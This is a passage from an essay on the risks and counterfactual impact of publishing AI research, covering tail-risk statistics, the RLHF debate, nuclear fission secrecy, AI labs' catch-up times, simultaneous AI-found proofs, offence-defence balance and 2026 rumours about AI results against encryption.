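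*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) reanalyses the same epidemics and finds the evidence inconclusive. The deaths may follow a Pareto tail, but distributions with thinner tails could fit them equally well. Some of these, such as the lognormal, are still heavy-tailed, so the criticism casts more doubt on the infinite mean than on the claim that a few epidemics cause most of the deaths.

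Cirillo and Taleb's *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applies a similar analysis to wars. A war cannot kill more people than are alive, so they transformed the death tolls to remove this upper limit, estimated the tail of the transformed data and converted the result back. The resulting "shadow mean", which allows for wars larger than any on record, was finite and considerably higher than the historical average. They also found no trend in the number of conflicts over the last 500 years and rejected the claim that history shows the world becoming more peaceful.

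But the exact shape of the tail is no more certain for wars than for epidemics. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* finds that a lognormal is plausible for wars as well. Death tolls may also be least reliable for the largest events. Historians long estimated the deaths from one Chinese rebellion by the fall in recorded population between tax censuses, but some of that fall may have occurred only because fewer tax collectors were left to count people.

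### The gap in the evidence

None of these records shows that published AI research has a heavy tail of harm. Epidemics can kill millions of people even when no scientific paper contributed to them. Anyone who uses them as evidence about publication has to argue that a published result could cause, enlarge or fail to prevent a similar event.

Knowing how a harm spreads helps us choose the right analogy for it. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb criticises epidemiologists who compared the early risk of COVID-19 with the risk of drowning in a swimming pool. Unlike a drowning, one infection can cause many more. A published program that anyone can copy and run against thousands of computers at once behaves more like an infection. If a method needs a skilled person to spend weeks on each victim, its harms add up more like drownings.

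This reasoning applies better to misuse than to acceleration. Analysts can at least compare many breaches or epidemics, but AI has developed only once, and nobody can observe what would have happened if researchers had published less. Estimates of severe harm from acceleration therefore depend on theory and expert forecasts.

The lack of data doesn't favour either side. No AI paper is known to have caused a catastrophe, but by the rule of three discussed earlier, this cannot rule out rare disasters.

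A register of misuse cases, including minor ones, that investigators had traced to particular publications would be better evidence. If the tail is thin, the largest case's share of the total loss should shrink as the register grows. If new cases keep dwarfing all the earlier ones, the tail is probably heavy. The register would need many cases to be informative, and it might still be missing the most severe kinds of harm.

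Experiments could provide evidence sooner. Researchers could give one group a new result and another group only older material, and compare how well each performs a harmless task that requires the same skills as a dangerous one. If the new result made little difference because both groups lacked laboratory skill, for example, that lack of skill would limit the harm that publishing the result could do. Repeated findings like this across many kinds of research would be good evidence of a thin tail, at least until AI systems could supply the missing skill.

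## How much does publishing a result change what happens?

The counterfactual impact of publishing a result depends largely on how long other people would otherwise have taken to find it.

### Counting the months

Suppose an author has found a cheaper way to train AI models. She thinks there is an 80% chance that her rivals would find it themselves in 4 months, and a 20% chance that they would overlook the idea and take 24. By her estimate, publishing gives them the method 8 months sooner on average (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 24). The unlikely case accounts for 4.8 of those 8 months, or 60%.

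She could truthfully tell a colleague that others would probably have the method within 4 months, but the average wait is twice that long. If the unlikely case took 48 months instead of 24, the most likely wait would still be 4 months, but the average would rise to 12.8 months, and the unlikely case would account for 75% of that average.

When more groups work on a problem, one of them is likely to solve it sooner. Suppose one group would need 24 months on average and is equally likely to succeed at any moment. Six such groups working independently would produce a first success after 4 months on average. But real groups are not independent, because they read the same papers and hire from the same universities. They may all ignore the same idea, in which case six groups are hardly faster than one.

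Copying also takes time. If readers need 2 months to get a published method working, publication saves 6 months on average instead of 8, and the unlikely case accounts for 73% of the saving. An estimate therefore needs both the time it takes to find an unpublished method and the time it takes to copy a published one. Laboratories that copy each other's papers within weeks might still have needed years to find the same methods unaided, so the copying time can't be used in place of the discovery time.

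A rival who finds the method after 4 months may also keep it secret, leaving students, small companies and criminals without it. Publication could give them the method much more than 8 months earlier.

### Would others have done it anyway?

Alignment researchers argued about this in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT became famous. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his part in developing the technique at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. Leaving aside its safety benefits, he argued that it had so far made little difference to AI companies' profits, and that the more valuable it became, the more certain it was that somebody else would develop it. He expected safety researchers to contribute only a small part of capability progress,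 because they were few and were not trying to speed it up.

In a footnote he added later, Christiano guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He called these wild guesses, but they are consistent with each other, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

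Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, thought the effect was far larger. He said ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, effects he compared to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to training with human feedback, and said almost no other laboratory had set up the technique between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He put that gap at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which helps his case. The one exception he named was Anthropic, which he set aside because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

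DeepMind is a second exception. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, it described Sparrow, a chatbot it had trained with human feedback. But Geoffrey Irving, one of Sparrow's authors, had earlier started a team at OpenAI to apply the technique to language models. In both cases people carried the technique from one company to another, so neither is a good example of independent discovery. OpenAI had also published the basic method in 2017. If other laboratories were slow to adopt a technique they could read about, they would probably have been slow to invent it.

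Christiano replied that human feedback was not the main reason for ChatGPT's success. In his view, people had not noticed how good language models had become, and OpenAI gave them one that could hold a conversation and was easy to try. He thought that ordinary training on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect, and that people would soon have realized what models could do anyway.

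He also objected that people credit the AI boom to so many events that their supposed effects add up to far more than the boom itself. This is a fair warning against exaggeration, but counterfactual impacts can add up to more than 100%. If a product needs both a good model and a simple website to sell, removing either one loses all the sales, so each has a counterfactual impact of 100%.

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, answered Christiano in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. He argued that markets become efficient only when many well-informed people compete hard. Few researchers worked at the cutting edge of machine learning, and they were under little commercial pressure before ChatGPT, so an idea that seemed obvious to one of them might not have occurred to the rest. His example was chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to reason step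 by step to get better answers. By Miotti's account, a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's models, knew of this technique for some years before it became widely known and laboratories began to train models to reason this way.

The trick is a good example of how laboratories can overlook a simple and useful idea, since it needed no equipment or special skill, only someone to try it and tell others. But it is a single case that Miotti chose to support his argument, and one commenter asked why he thought the delay had slowed progress "drastically". Even though the idea spread late, it may have spread before it could make much difference, because early models were too weak to benefit greatly from reasoning step by step.

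### Do small early gains grow?

Miotti also argued that progress compounds, so even a slight speed-up early on can bring catastrophe much closer. Commenters on the post showed that this does not follow from the exponential curve he used. If capability doubles every d months, an improvement that multiplies capability by g brings every later level forward by d × log₂(g) months. With a doubling time of 8 months, a 10% improvement brings later levels forward by about 1.1 months, whether it comes early or late.

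Compounding matters if progress speeds up further progress more strongly than that, as it might if AI systems did much of the research. Suppose the rate of progress is proportional to the square of the current capability level. The time left until capability becomes infinite in this model is then inversely proportional to the current level, so a 10% improvement cuts the remaining time by about 9%. That is 11 months if ten years remain and 1.1 months if one year remains. One commenter suggested that Miotti's claim might still hold under a model of this kind, but was quite uncertain which model made the most sense.

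Both calculations assume that nobody else would have made the improvement. If rivals would have found it four months later, the field is ahead for only four months, unless the head start leads to something lasting, such as new investment or a further discovery that builds on the first. Christiano and Habryka's underlying disagreement was about what would have happened anyway. Both accepted that ChatGPT set off a wave of interest in AI, but Christiano thought the wave was coming anyway and Habryka thought OpenAI had added to it.

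Christiano's argument is strong for techniques that solve an obvious commercial problem, because companies have every reason to look for a solution, but it is weak as a general excuse for publishing. Two groups may each publish a finding because the other would have done so, even though it would have come out much later if both had withheld it. The argument also describes the typical case, but in the 8-month example most of the effect came from the idea that everyone else overlooked.

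### What happened when governments and companies restricted research

Three groups of economists have studied events that cut researchers off from each other's work. None measured how long rediscovery takes, but their results suggest that outsiders can't easily find everything for themselves.

In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, Daniel Gross studied the United States during the Second World War, when the patent office ordered the inventors behind more than 11,000 patent applications to keep their inventions secret. It lifted the orders in bulk when the war ended. Gross compared the affected inventions and types of technology with others. He found that secrecy held back commercial use and later inventions that built on the secret ones, and that it seems to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. Affected firms also moved their patenting into other areas, a shift that lasted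 until at least 1960.

If other inventors had quickly found the same things, secrecy would have made little difference to later work. But officials chose these inventions for their military importance, and a wartime government could punish anyone who talked. Some of the missing work may also have gone into other subjects.

The First World War split scientists into two camps, and a boycott of German and Austrian scientists kept them apart for years after the fighting ended. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger studied the effects of this split in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*. Because the war disrupted everyone's work, they compared scientists whose fields had relied on leading research from abroad with scientists whose fields had relied on leading research from home. Those who lost access to the foreign research their fields had relied on published fewer papers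 in top journals, produced less research that earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

The losses were twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. This suggests that the value of access is concentrated in a few papers that scientists could not easily replace with their own work. However, the split also stopped visits, conferences and letters, so journals account for only part of the effect.

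The third event was smaller and more gradual. In the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with the chemical company DuPont that made it cheaper and simpler for academics to use certain genetically engineered mice. *Of Mice and Academics*, by Fiona Murray and four colleagues, compared later research that built on these mice with research that built on engineered mice the agreements did not cover. Easier access brought in new researchers and widened the range of topics they explored. It did not reduce the creation of new kinds of mice, which could have happened if inventors needed exclusive rights to make the work worthwhile.

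This study is about copying, since scientists had already published papers describing the mice. Even so, access to the mice and permission to use them made a difference. A laboratory that publishes a paper about an AI model but withholds the code and weights may likewise hold back much of the practical effect.

### The attempt to hide nuclear fission

In late 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it, and they published the discovery in January 1939. Physicists immediately wanted to know whether each split releases more neutrons, because those neutrons could split other atoms and make a chain reaction possible.

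Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that a chain reaction could power a bomb and asked colleagues to keep their measurements private. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same problem. Some of the Americans agreed to wait, but Joliot's group did not. In March it reported in Nature that fission releases neutrons, and in April it overestimated the number at about 3.5 per fission, which would be more than enough for a chain reaction. The Americans then published too. Also in April, scientists in Germany wrote to their government about uranium, and one letter raised the possibility of an extraordinarily powerful explosive.

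Szilard's first attempt at secrecy failed because one group could undo it by publishing. The failure may not have mattered much, since fission was already public, several groups were measuring neutrons, and German physicists could do the experiment too. Secrecy would perhaps have delayed the result by a few weeks or months.

A second attempt began in 1940, after Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published their discovery of element 93 in June. The discovery pointed towards plutonium, a material for bombs, and British physicists objected to its publication. The American physicist Gregory Breit then organised a system in which journal editors sent sensitive papers to a committee, and authors agreed to delay publication until it was safe. The system held because it covered nearly everyone working on fission in the United States.

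Physicists held back measurements on graphite, among other results. A simple reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. At Columbia University, Enrico Fermi and his colleagues found that sufficiently pure graphite would work, and Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe made a similar measurement but found that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his sample was impure. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly from one plant in Norway.

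Szilard's secrecy may have changed Germany's choice of reactor material without changing the outcome of the war, although a popular conclusion is that it kept Germany from building a working reactor. If the Columbia figures had appeared in a journal, Bothe or a colleague would have had a reason to look for a mistake. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, identified impurities as the problem, and German officials seem to have judged that making graphite pure enough would cost too much. Germany also never put resources on the American scale into a bomb.

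Even so, the episode shows that finding a result can be harder than copying it. An expert who knew what to measure got the wrong answer, while a reader of the Columbia paper would have learned the right one in an afternoon.

The halt in publication also revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped carrying papers on fission. He concluded from this alone that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Soviet spies supplied far more detail.

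### How fast AI laboratories catch up

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning and that results improved with more training and more time to think, but it kept the details of the method and the model's full reasoning private. Just over four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of comparable ability, along with the model's weights and a paper describing its training.

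Copying the published method was much faster. Within days, researchers at Berkeley reported reproducing its central effect in a small model that played a number game, using less than $30 of computing. This was far from rebuilding R1, but it showed that the basic method worked for other people.

The four months don't cleanly measure how long it takes to find a secret method, because rivals knew from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked and roughly where to look. DeepSeek had also published a reinforcement learning method in February 2024, before o1 appeared, and later used it for R1. It might have reached the same result without OpenAI, though nobody knows how much later.

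Researchers also compare the best closed models with the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. The second estimate roughly indicates the same lag, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are closed. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in April 2026 that DeepSeek put its own V4 model three to six months behind the frontier.

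These lags show that rivals soon match a model's general performance even when its developer withholds the weights and methods. They are weaker evidence of how long any single method stays secret, because a rival can match test scores by using different techniques, using more computing power, or training on the model's answers. A method could therefore stay secret for years while the overall gap remained at a few months.

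Staff also take knowledge with them when they change employers, as happened with human feedback. Rumours reach more people, though with less detail. In *Every call*, Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that many earlier rumours about mathematical breakthroughs at AI companies had turned out to be correct. He also said he had specific information that the companies would soon release a major theoretical advance in breaking codes that would not endanger any system now in use.

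Rumours can also mislead. A few days earlier, Aaronson had mentioned hearing that OpenAI, Anthropic or both could quickly factor large numbers, which would break the widely used encryption system RSA. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) recounts that the comment spread on social media, and that he then added that what he considered almost certain was far from a fast factoring method. No one has publicly demonstrated a practical attack of this kind. A rival who believed the original rumour might have spent months on the wrong problem.

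### Two proofs on the same day

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic published its AI's proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979. OpenAI published its own proof the same day, about six hours later according to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. The theorem is about the mathematics of computation and does not itself make AI systems more capable, but its proof is an unusually clear case of simultaneous discovery.

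The conjecture concerns two formulas, the determinant and the permanent, that each turn a square grid of numbers into a single number. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly even for large grids. The permanent is the same formula with every minus sign changed to a plus, and nobody has found a fast way to calculate it. The conjecture implies that no fast way exists using only addition and multiplication. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that calculating the permanent of an n × n grid this way takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c > 0, which exceeds any fixed power of n when n is large enough.

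Had Anthropic not published, the theorem would apparently have come from OpenAI six hours later with a slightly weaker bound, since OpenAI's exponent was 5/4 instead of 4/3. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought from a first look that the two proofs used similar techniques, while РБК-Україна reported that parts of them differed. The computer program Lean had checked the logic of both proofs, but Anthropic acknowledged that no human mathematician had checked its own, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* noted.

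The two results were published six hours apart, but they may have been discovered further apart. OpenAI could have had its proof for weeks and released it because Anthropic had published first. Something like this happened that month with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Hours after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof he had developed with Claude, a Stanford mathematician released a competing proof by a colleague who had worked without AI. According to TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*, the first announcement seems to have left less time to check the competing proof, and readers soon found possible problems in it. Publishing a result can change when other people publish, as well as what they know.

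An earlier pair of results is better evidence because both companies gave a date of discovery. On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported that OpenAI dated its proof to 16 October and said it checked the proof in Lean the next day. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reported that Anthropic, which announced its result a few hours after OpenAI, gave the same discovery date. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped formulate the hypothesis, was shocked that it all happened on one day.

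If two unconnected groups each solved the problem on a random day of the same year, the chance of both solving it on the same day would be 1 in 365. A common cause is more likely. The companies have similar models that improve at about the same time, and they try them on the same famous problems. A rumour that one company had succeeded could also have prompted the other to look for a solution. On either explanation, one company's silence would not have kept the result from the other for long. The dates are the companies' own claims.

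### Does AI shorten rediscovery?

AI systems can now search for results for the price of a few hours of an expert's time. In October 2026 OpenAI released claimed solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 open mathematics problems it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimated the computing cost of each result at $100 to $1,000. They also noted that OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

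If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, OpenAI spent roughly $1,100 to $11,000 per solution, about 11 times the cost of the successful attempt alone. OpenAI claimed that an earlier set of ten problems cost under $2,000 each, but Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success.

A rival that knew which 372 problems had been solved could skip most of the other 3,600. Announcing a success without the proof might therefore remove most of the work of finding it again. Bostrom argues that knowing something is possible can be enough to help others reproduce it, and this applies more strongly when a machine can work through a list of targets.

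Mathematics is the easiest case, however, because a program can check a proof with little computing power. To test a new training method, a laboratory has to train models with it, and some of the largest gains appear only at a scale that few laboratories can afford. AI may therefore speed up the invention of new methods more than it speeds up testing them.

Access to the best AI systems is also unequal. Ramamohan Paturi, another co-author of the hypothesis, said in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that releasing a proof does not give people equal access to the tools that produced it. Two companies with similar models may rediscover each other's results within days, while a university or a criminal group without such a model still needs years. Publication would then change little between the leading companies but a lot for everyone else.

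In the training-method example, suppose AI cuts the likely wait from 4 months to 1 but doesn't shorten the unlikely 24-month wait, which occurs when rivals overlook the idea or cannot afford to test it. Publication would still bring the method forward by 5.6 months on average, and the unlikely case would now account for 86% of that average. If AI systems also find the ideas that people overlook, both waits could shrink and the average would fall much further. Nobody has yet measured which of these is happening in AI research.

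## Does publication help attackers more than defenders?

A published result reaches people who want to do harm as well as people who could prevent it. The offence-defence balance of disclosure describes which group gains more. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine this balance. The paper covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the ordinary benefits of science, so a result that helps attackers more than defenders might still be worth publishing.

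### What the balance depends on

Publication helps attackers only if they would not have had the knowledge anyway, whether by working it out themselves or by getting it from other attackers. The evidence on rediscovery in the previous section mostly concerned leading AI companies, and few criminals have comparable skill or computing power. Shevlane and Dafoe caution against judging all wrongdoers by the most capable ones. A state's intelligence service may learn nothing from a paper that would be very useful to a gang of fraudsters.

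The attacker must also be able to understand and use the result. Publication therefore most helps people who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what the author releases. An original idea mostly helps experts who could not quite have thought of it themselves. Code helps people with less skill, and trained weights help people who cannot afford to train a model themselves.

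Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. Large technology companies employ many AI researchers and are among the most likely to find a result on their own, so publication may add little to their defences.

Defenders then have to turn what they learn into protection. Publication helps them more if it brings new people to work on a solution, if an effective solution exists, and if that solution can spread quickly and cheaply. Sometimes no solution exists. A centrifuge design helps a country make material for a bomb, but it doesn't help the neighbouring country build a better shelter. In other cases a solution exists but is hard to spread. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in master-key locks. The only complete fix was to replace the whole system in each building, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible.

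The more severe the threat, the more good or harm disclosure does. If a paper helps defenders more than attackers, a more severe threat is a stronger reason to publish it.

### A software flaw that developers can patch

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It called its plan for a staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a practice from computer security. Critics also drew on computer security. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, published his own team's text generator in full and argued that researchers need access to such tools to guard against misuse. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 to show that an attacker could do the same. One of them contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the delay of about a month that is common before disclosing a software flaw.

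Shevlane and Dafoe replied that these arguments depend on facts about software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Finding a flaw is also normally easier than making a scientific discovery, so attackers are fairly likely to find it themselves and secrecy gives less protection. These facts make a good case for publishing a flaw once the software's developer has had time to fix it. An AI researcher who wants to use the same argument has to show that similar facts hold for her result.

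Sometimes they fail to hold even for software. In June 2025 Microsoft researchers told AI companies about a weakness that could let an eavesdropper guess the subject of an encrypted chatbot conversation, and they published it in November. According to Live Science's *Popular AI chatbots have an alarming encryption flaw*, Microsoft and OpenAI deployed fixes, but other companies declined to, and some never replied. The researchers did not say which companies had not fixed it. Publication put those companies' customers at risk without giving them a patch, unless the publicity later persuaded the companies to act.

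### Convincing synthetic media

Many misuses of AI exploit social habits, which are harder to change than code. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that is hard to give up. Warning the public has a drawback, because people who learn to distrust what they hear will also disbelieve true reports.

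Most of the factors favour the attacker in voice fraud. Few fraudsters could develop a voice generator, but many could use one that somebody else had published. The defenders include everyone with a telephone, and there is no central place to install a fix.

The best argument for publishing a model that generates fake content is that defenders can use its output to train a detector. A University of Washington team released Grover, a model that writes false news articles, partly for this reason. But the team found that the articles its detector missed were harder to detect in future, unless the detector could train on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could deliberately select such articles, so publishing a detector may also help attackers. Detecting cloned voices might also require monitoring private calls, and some genuine callers would trigger false alarms.

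Developers can instead mark a model's output as it is produced. Aaronson designed a watermark for text at OpenAI, which he described in *My Christmas gift* (2025) and the posts before it. It hides a statistical signal in the choice of words, which someone with the key can detect. OpenAI never deployed it, partly because it feared losing customers. Google DeepMind uses a very similar watermark but has given few people access to the detection tool. Translating the text can remove the signal, and anyone who runs published weights on their own computer can leave the watermark out.

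Publishing the weights of a convincing voice generator probably helps attackers more, at least until banks and employers stop accepting a voice as proof of identity. But most voice fraud harms one victim at a time, so it is probably less likely to cause extreme losses than a weakness in something that everyone uses.

### The reported results on encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks, governments and websites rely on a few encryption methods, so a practical way to break one could harm all its users at once. In November 2026, reports spread that AI companies held unpublished results of this kind.

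The main source was Aaronson's blog, where he repeated the rumour about fast factoring and RSA in a comment but said he did not know how much to believe it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reports that he later struck the comment out. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) reports that he also asked people not to cite him as confirming the rumour.

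In a post on 25 November, Aaronson kept to a broader claim. He was "virtually certain", based on several sources he trusted, that the companies had one or more major results that would break some encryption now in use. As Infobae reports, he was much less confident about what the results were. He had seen no details and accepted that the story might have changed as it passed from person to person. He had no concrete information about rumours of results that would put current systems in immediate danger, but felt obliged to take them seriously.

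On 30 November Anthropic published four theoretical papers, which may be the harmless advance in code-breaking that he had said was coming. They concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some problems about these grids seem to be hard even for a quantum computer, which could do some calculations far faster than an ordinary one. Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on such problems to protect data against future quantum computers. According to Anthropic's summary, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), an unreleased version of Claude found a method that would, in theory, let a quantum computer solve some of the underlying problems faster, but only for keys much longer than anyone uses. Older attacks are still faster against real keys.

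Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA), which advises on protecting the government's most sensitive systems, said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The NSA and two other agencies judged that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that encryption. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) points out that the agencies did not name the affected systems. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* adds that he could not yet give all the details.

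The NSA has therefore confirmed part of Aaronson's broader claim, but nobody in a position to know has confirmed the factoring rumour. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* notes that the government has not said whether the discoveries go beyond Anthropic's four papers. They may, since The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that several companies made disclosures.

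The NSA also still recommends lattice methods. In The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the investor Nic Carter suggests a laboratory may have found a faster way to break the older systems, or the NSA may just be worried about the lattice papers. The second explanation doesn't require a secret discovery, and the NSA was already urging people to leave the older systems because of the threat from quantum computers. By early December, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a practical attack on RSA.

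### When the remedy takes years

Suppose a company has a practical attack on a widely used encryption method. Defenders can switch to other methods, which many engineers are already installing, but installation takes a long time.

The switch to quantum-resistant encryption can be quick where a few companies control the software. Cloudflare reported in December 2026 that this encryption already protected 73% of the human traffic reaching its network. Equipment takes longer to switch. Many devices contain chips that check whether their basic software is genuine, and engineers may be unable to change the encryption in those chips after the device is sold. Owners would then have to buy new hardware. The US government has estimated that the transition will cost $7.1 billion for its own systems, excluding national security systems. An executive order in 2026 moved the federal deadline from 2035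 to 2030, while British guidance gives large organisations until 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

A short private warning does little in these circumstances. If owners replace their equipment at a steady rate over eight years, a two-month head start protects about 2% of them. To protect 90%, the company would have to keep the attack secret for more than seven years. It probably could not, because someone else might discover the attack independently. UC Santa Barbara's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* (2026) describes two teams that recently solved the same problem on the same day. Spies might also steal the result. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report that placed leading AI companies at or just below level 3 on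 a five-level security scale. Reuters could not verify the report.

New encryption also cannot protect data that someone has already copied. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. Suppose a hospital needs each record to stay secret for ten years and takes five years to replace its encryption. If an attack becomes practical in year 12, it will expose any records an eavesdropper copied between years 2 and 5, even though the hospital finished its upgrade seven years earlier.

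Publishing the full attack would therefore help attackers more for several years. But most defenders don't need the attack. A hospital can install new encryption without knowing how someone broke the old one, so a credible warning gives defenders much of the benefit while helping attackers less. The AI companies and the US government did roughly this in December.

Warnings of this kind also have drawbacks. Outsiders cannot check them, and rumours spread where information is missing. Ciaran Martin, formerly of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the AI companies' silence during the RSA scare "a clown show". Cryptographers who design the replacement methods also need to know how attacks work, or they may repeat the same weakness.

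Defenders have a strong case for publishing early, before anyone has installed a method. In July 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because so many new standards were still under consideration. An attack on a candidate standard lets its designers repair or reject it easily. The same attack ten years later could expose millions of devices. Whether publishing a result helps defenders or attackers can therefore depend on when it is published.

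Anthropic's lattice papers are a mixed case, since some systems already use the two standards. The company shared drafts with outside cryptographers before publication. It said the main result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes them efficient, but the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. These findings help people choose future standards. Publication also risked some overreaction. Daniele Micciancio, a cryptographer at the University of California, San Diego, warned that organisations that stopped upgrading would remain on systems such as RSA, which a much smaller quantum computer could break.

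Researchers may also stop publishing without saying so. In December 2025 Aaronson predicted that people who estimate how large a quantum computer must be to break deployed encryption would at some point keep their estimates private, and said they might already be doing so. If he is right, the absence of a published attack is weaker evidence that a system is safe than it used to be.

### Have attackers gained more so far?

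Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows AI helping both attackers and defenders, but does not measure who has gained more. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data and extort its owners, and had let the model make some tactical decisions. It also reported that another criminal, who had little technical skill, had used Claude to build and sell ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes both cases.

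These cases show that AI can move people who would otherwise have lacked the skill into the Goldilocks zone. They are weaker evidence about publication, because Anthropic had not published Claude's weights. It could watch for misuse and close accounts, which a developer cannot do once people run a model on their own machines. The people who counted the misuse also saw only their own customers' activity.

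In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, forecast that AI would transform attack and defence in computer security within months. CyberScoop reports that the alliance expected the hacking abilities of the leading models to become widely available within the year, even if companies tried to restrict them. If that forecast is right, withholding such abilities mainly delays their spread, and the value of the delay depends on whether defenders use it to fix their systems.

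A fair comparison would also count attacks that AI helped prevent, but these rarely have a victim or lead to a police report. Counts of known misuse therefore probably make attackers look more successful than they are.

### The marginal-risk test

Criminals wrote ransomware before they had AI, so a case of AI misuse does not show how much harm AI added. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes assessing marginal risk, the risk that an open-weight model adds to what people can already do with closed models, web search and other tools. The same test can apply to a paper or a piece of code.

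The assessor first describes a specific threat, then estimates how serious it already is and how well existing defences work. Next she looks for evidence that the release would make the threat worse, and considers how easily defenders could adapt. Finally, she states her assumptions and what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues compared earlier studies against these steps and found too little research to establish the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

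The test prevents people from blaming a release for harm that was already possible, but it does not always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in the case of sexual images made without the subject's consent.

Counting past incidents works less well as a way to judge whether publication helps attackers more than defenders when harm is rare and very large, because a small increase in risk can matter a great deal and still be impossible to measure. Suppose a release raises the yearly chance of a disaster that would kill a million people from 1 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000. That is an expected 50 extra deaths a year, but nobody could detect the change by counting disasters.

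Experiments on harmless tasks have a similar problem. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 can complete a difficult task without the release and 2 in 1,000 can with it. Researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that doubling at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 in each, there is a 74% chance that nobody in either group would succeed. An assessor might then report finding no marginal risk, which a careless reader could take to mean that there was none.

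Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If each of twenty releases raises a risk by 5% over the level before it, every assessor can truthfully call the increase small, but the risk ends up 2.65 times as high as it began.

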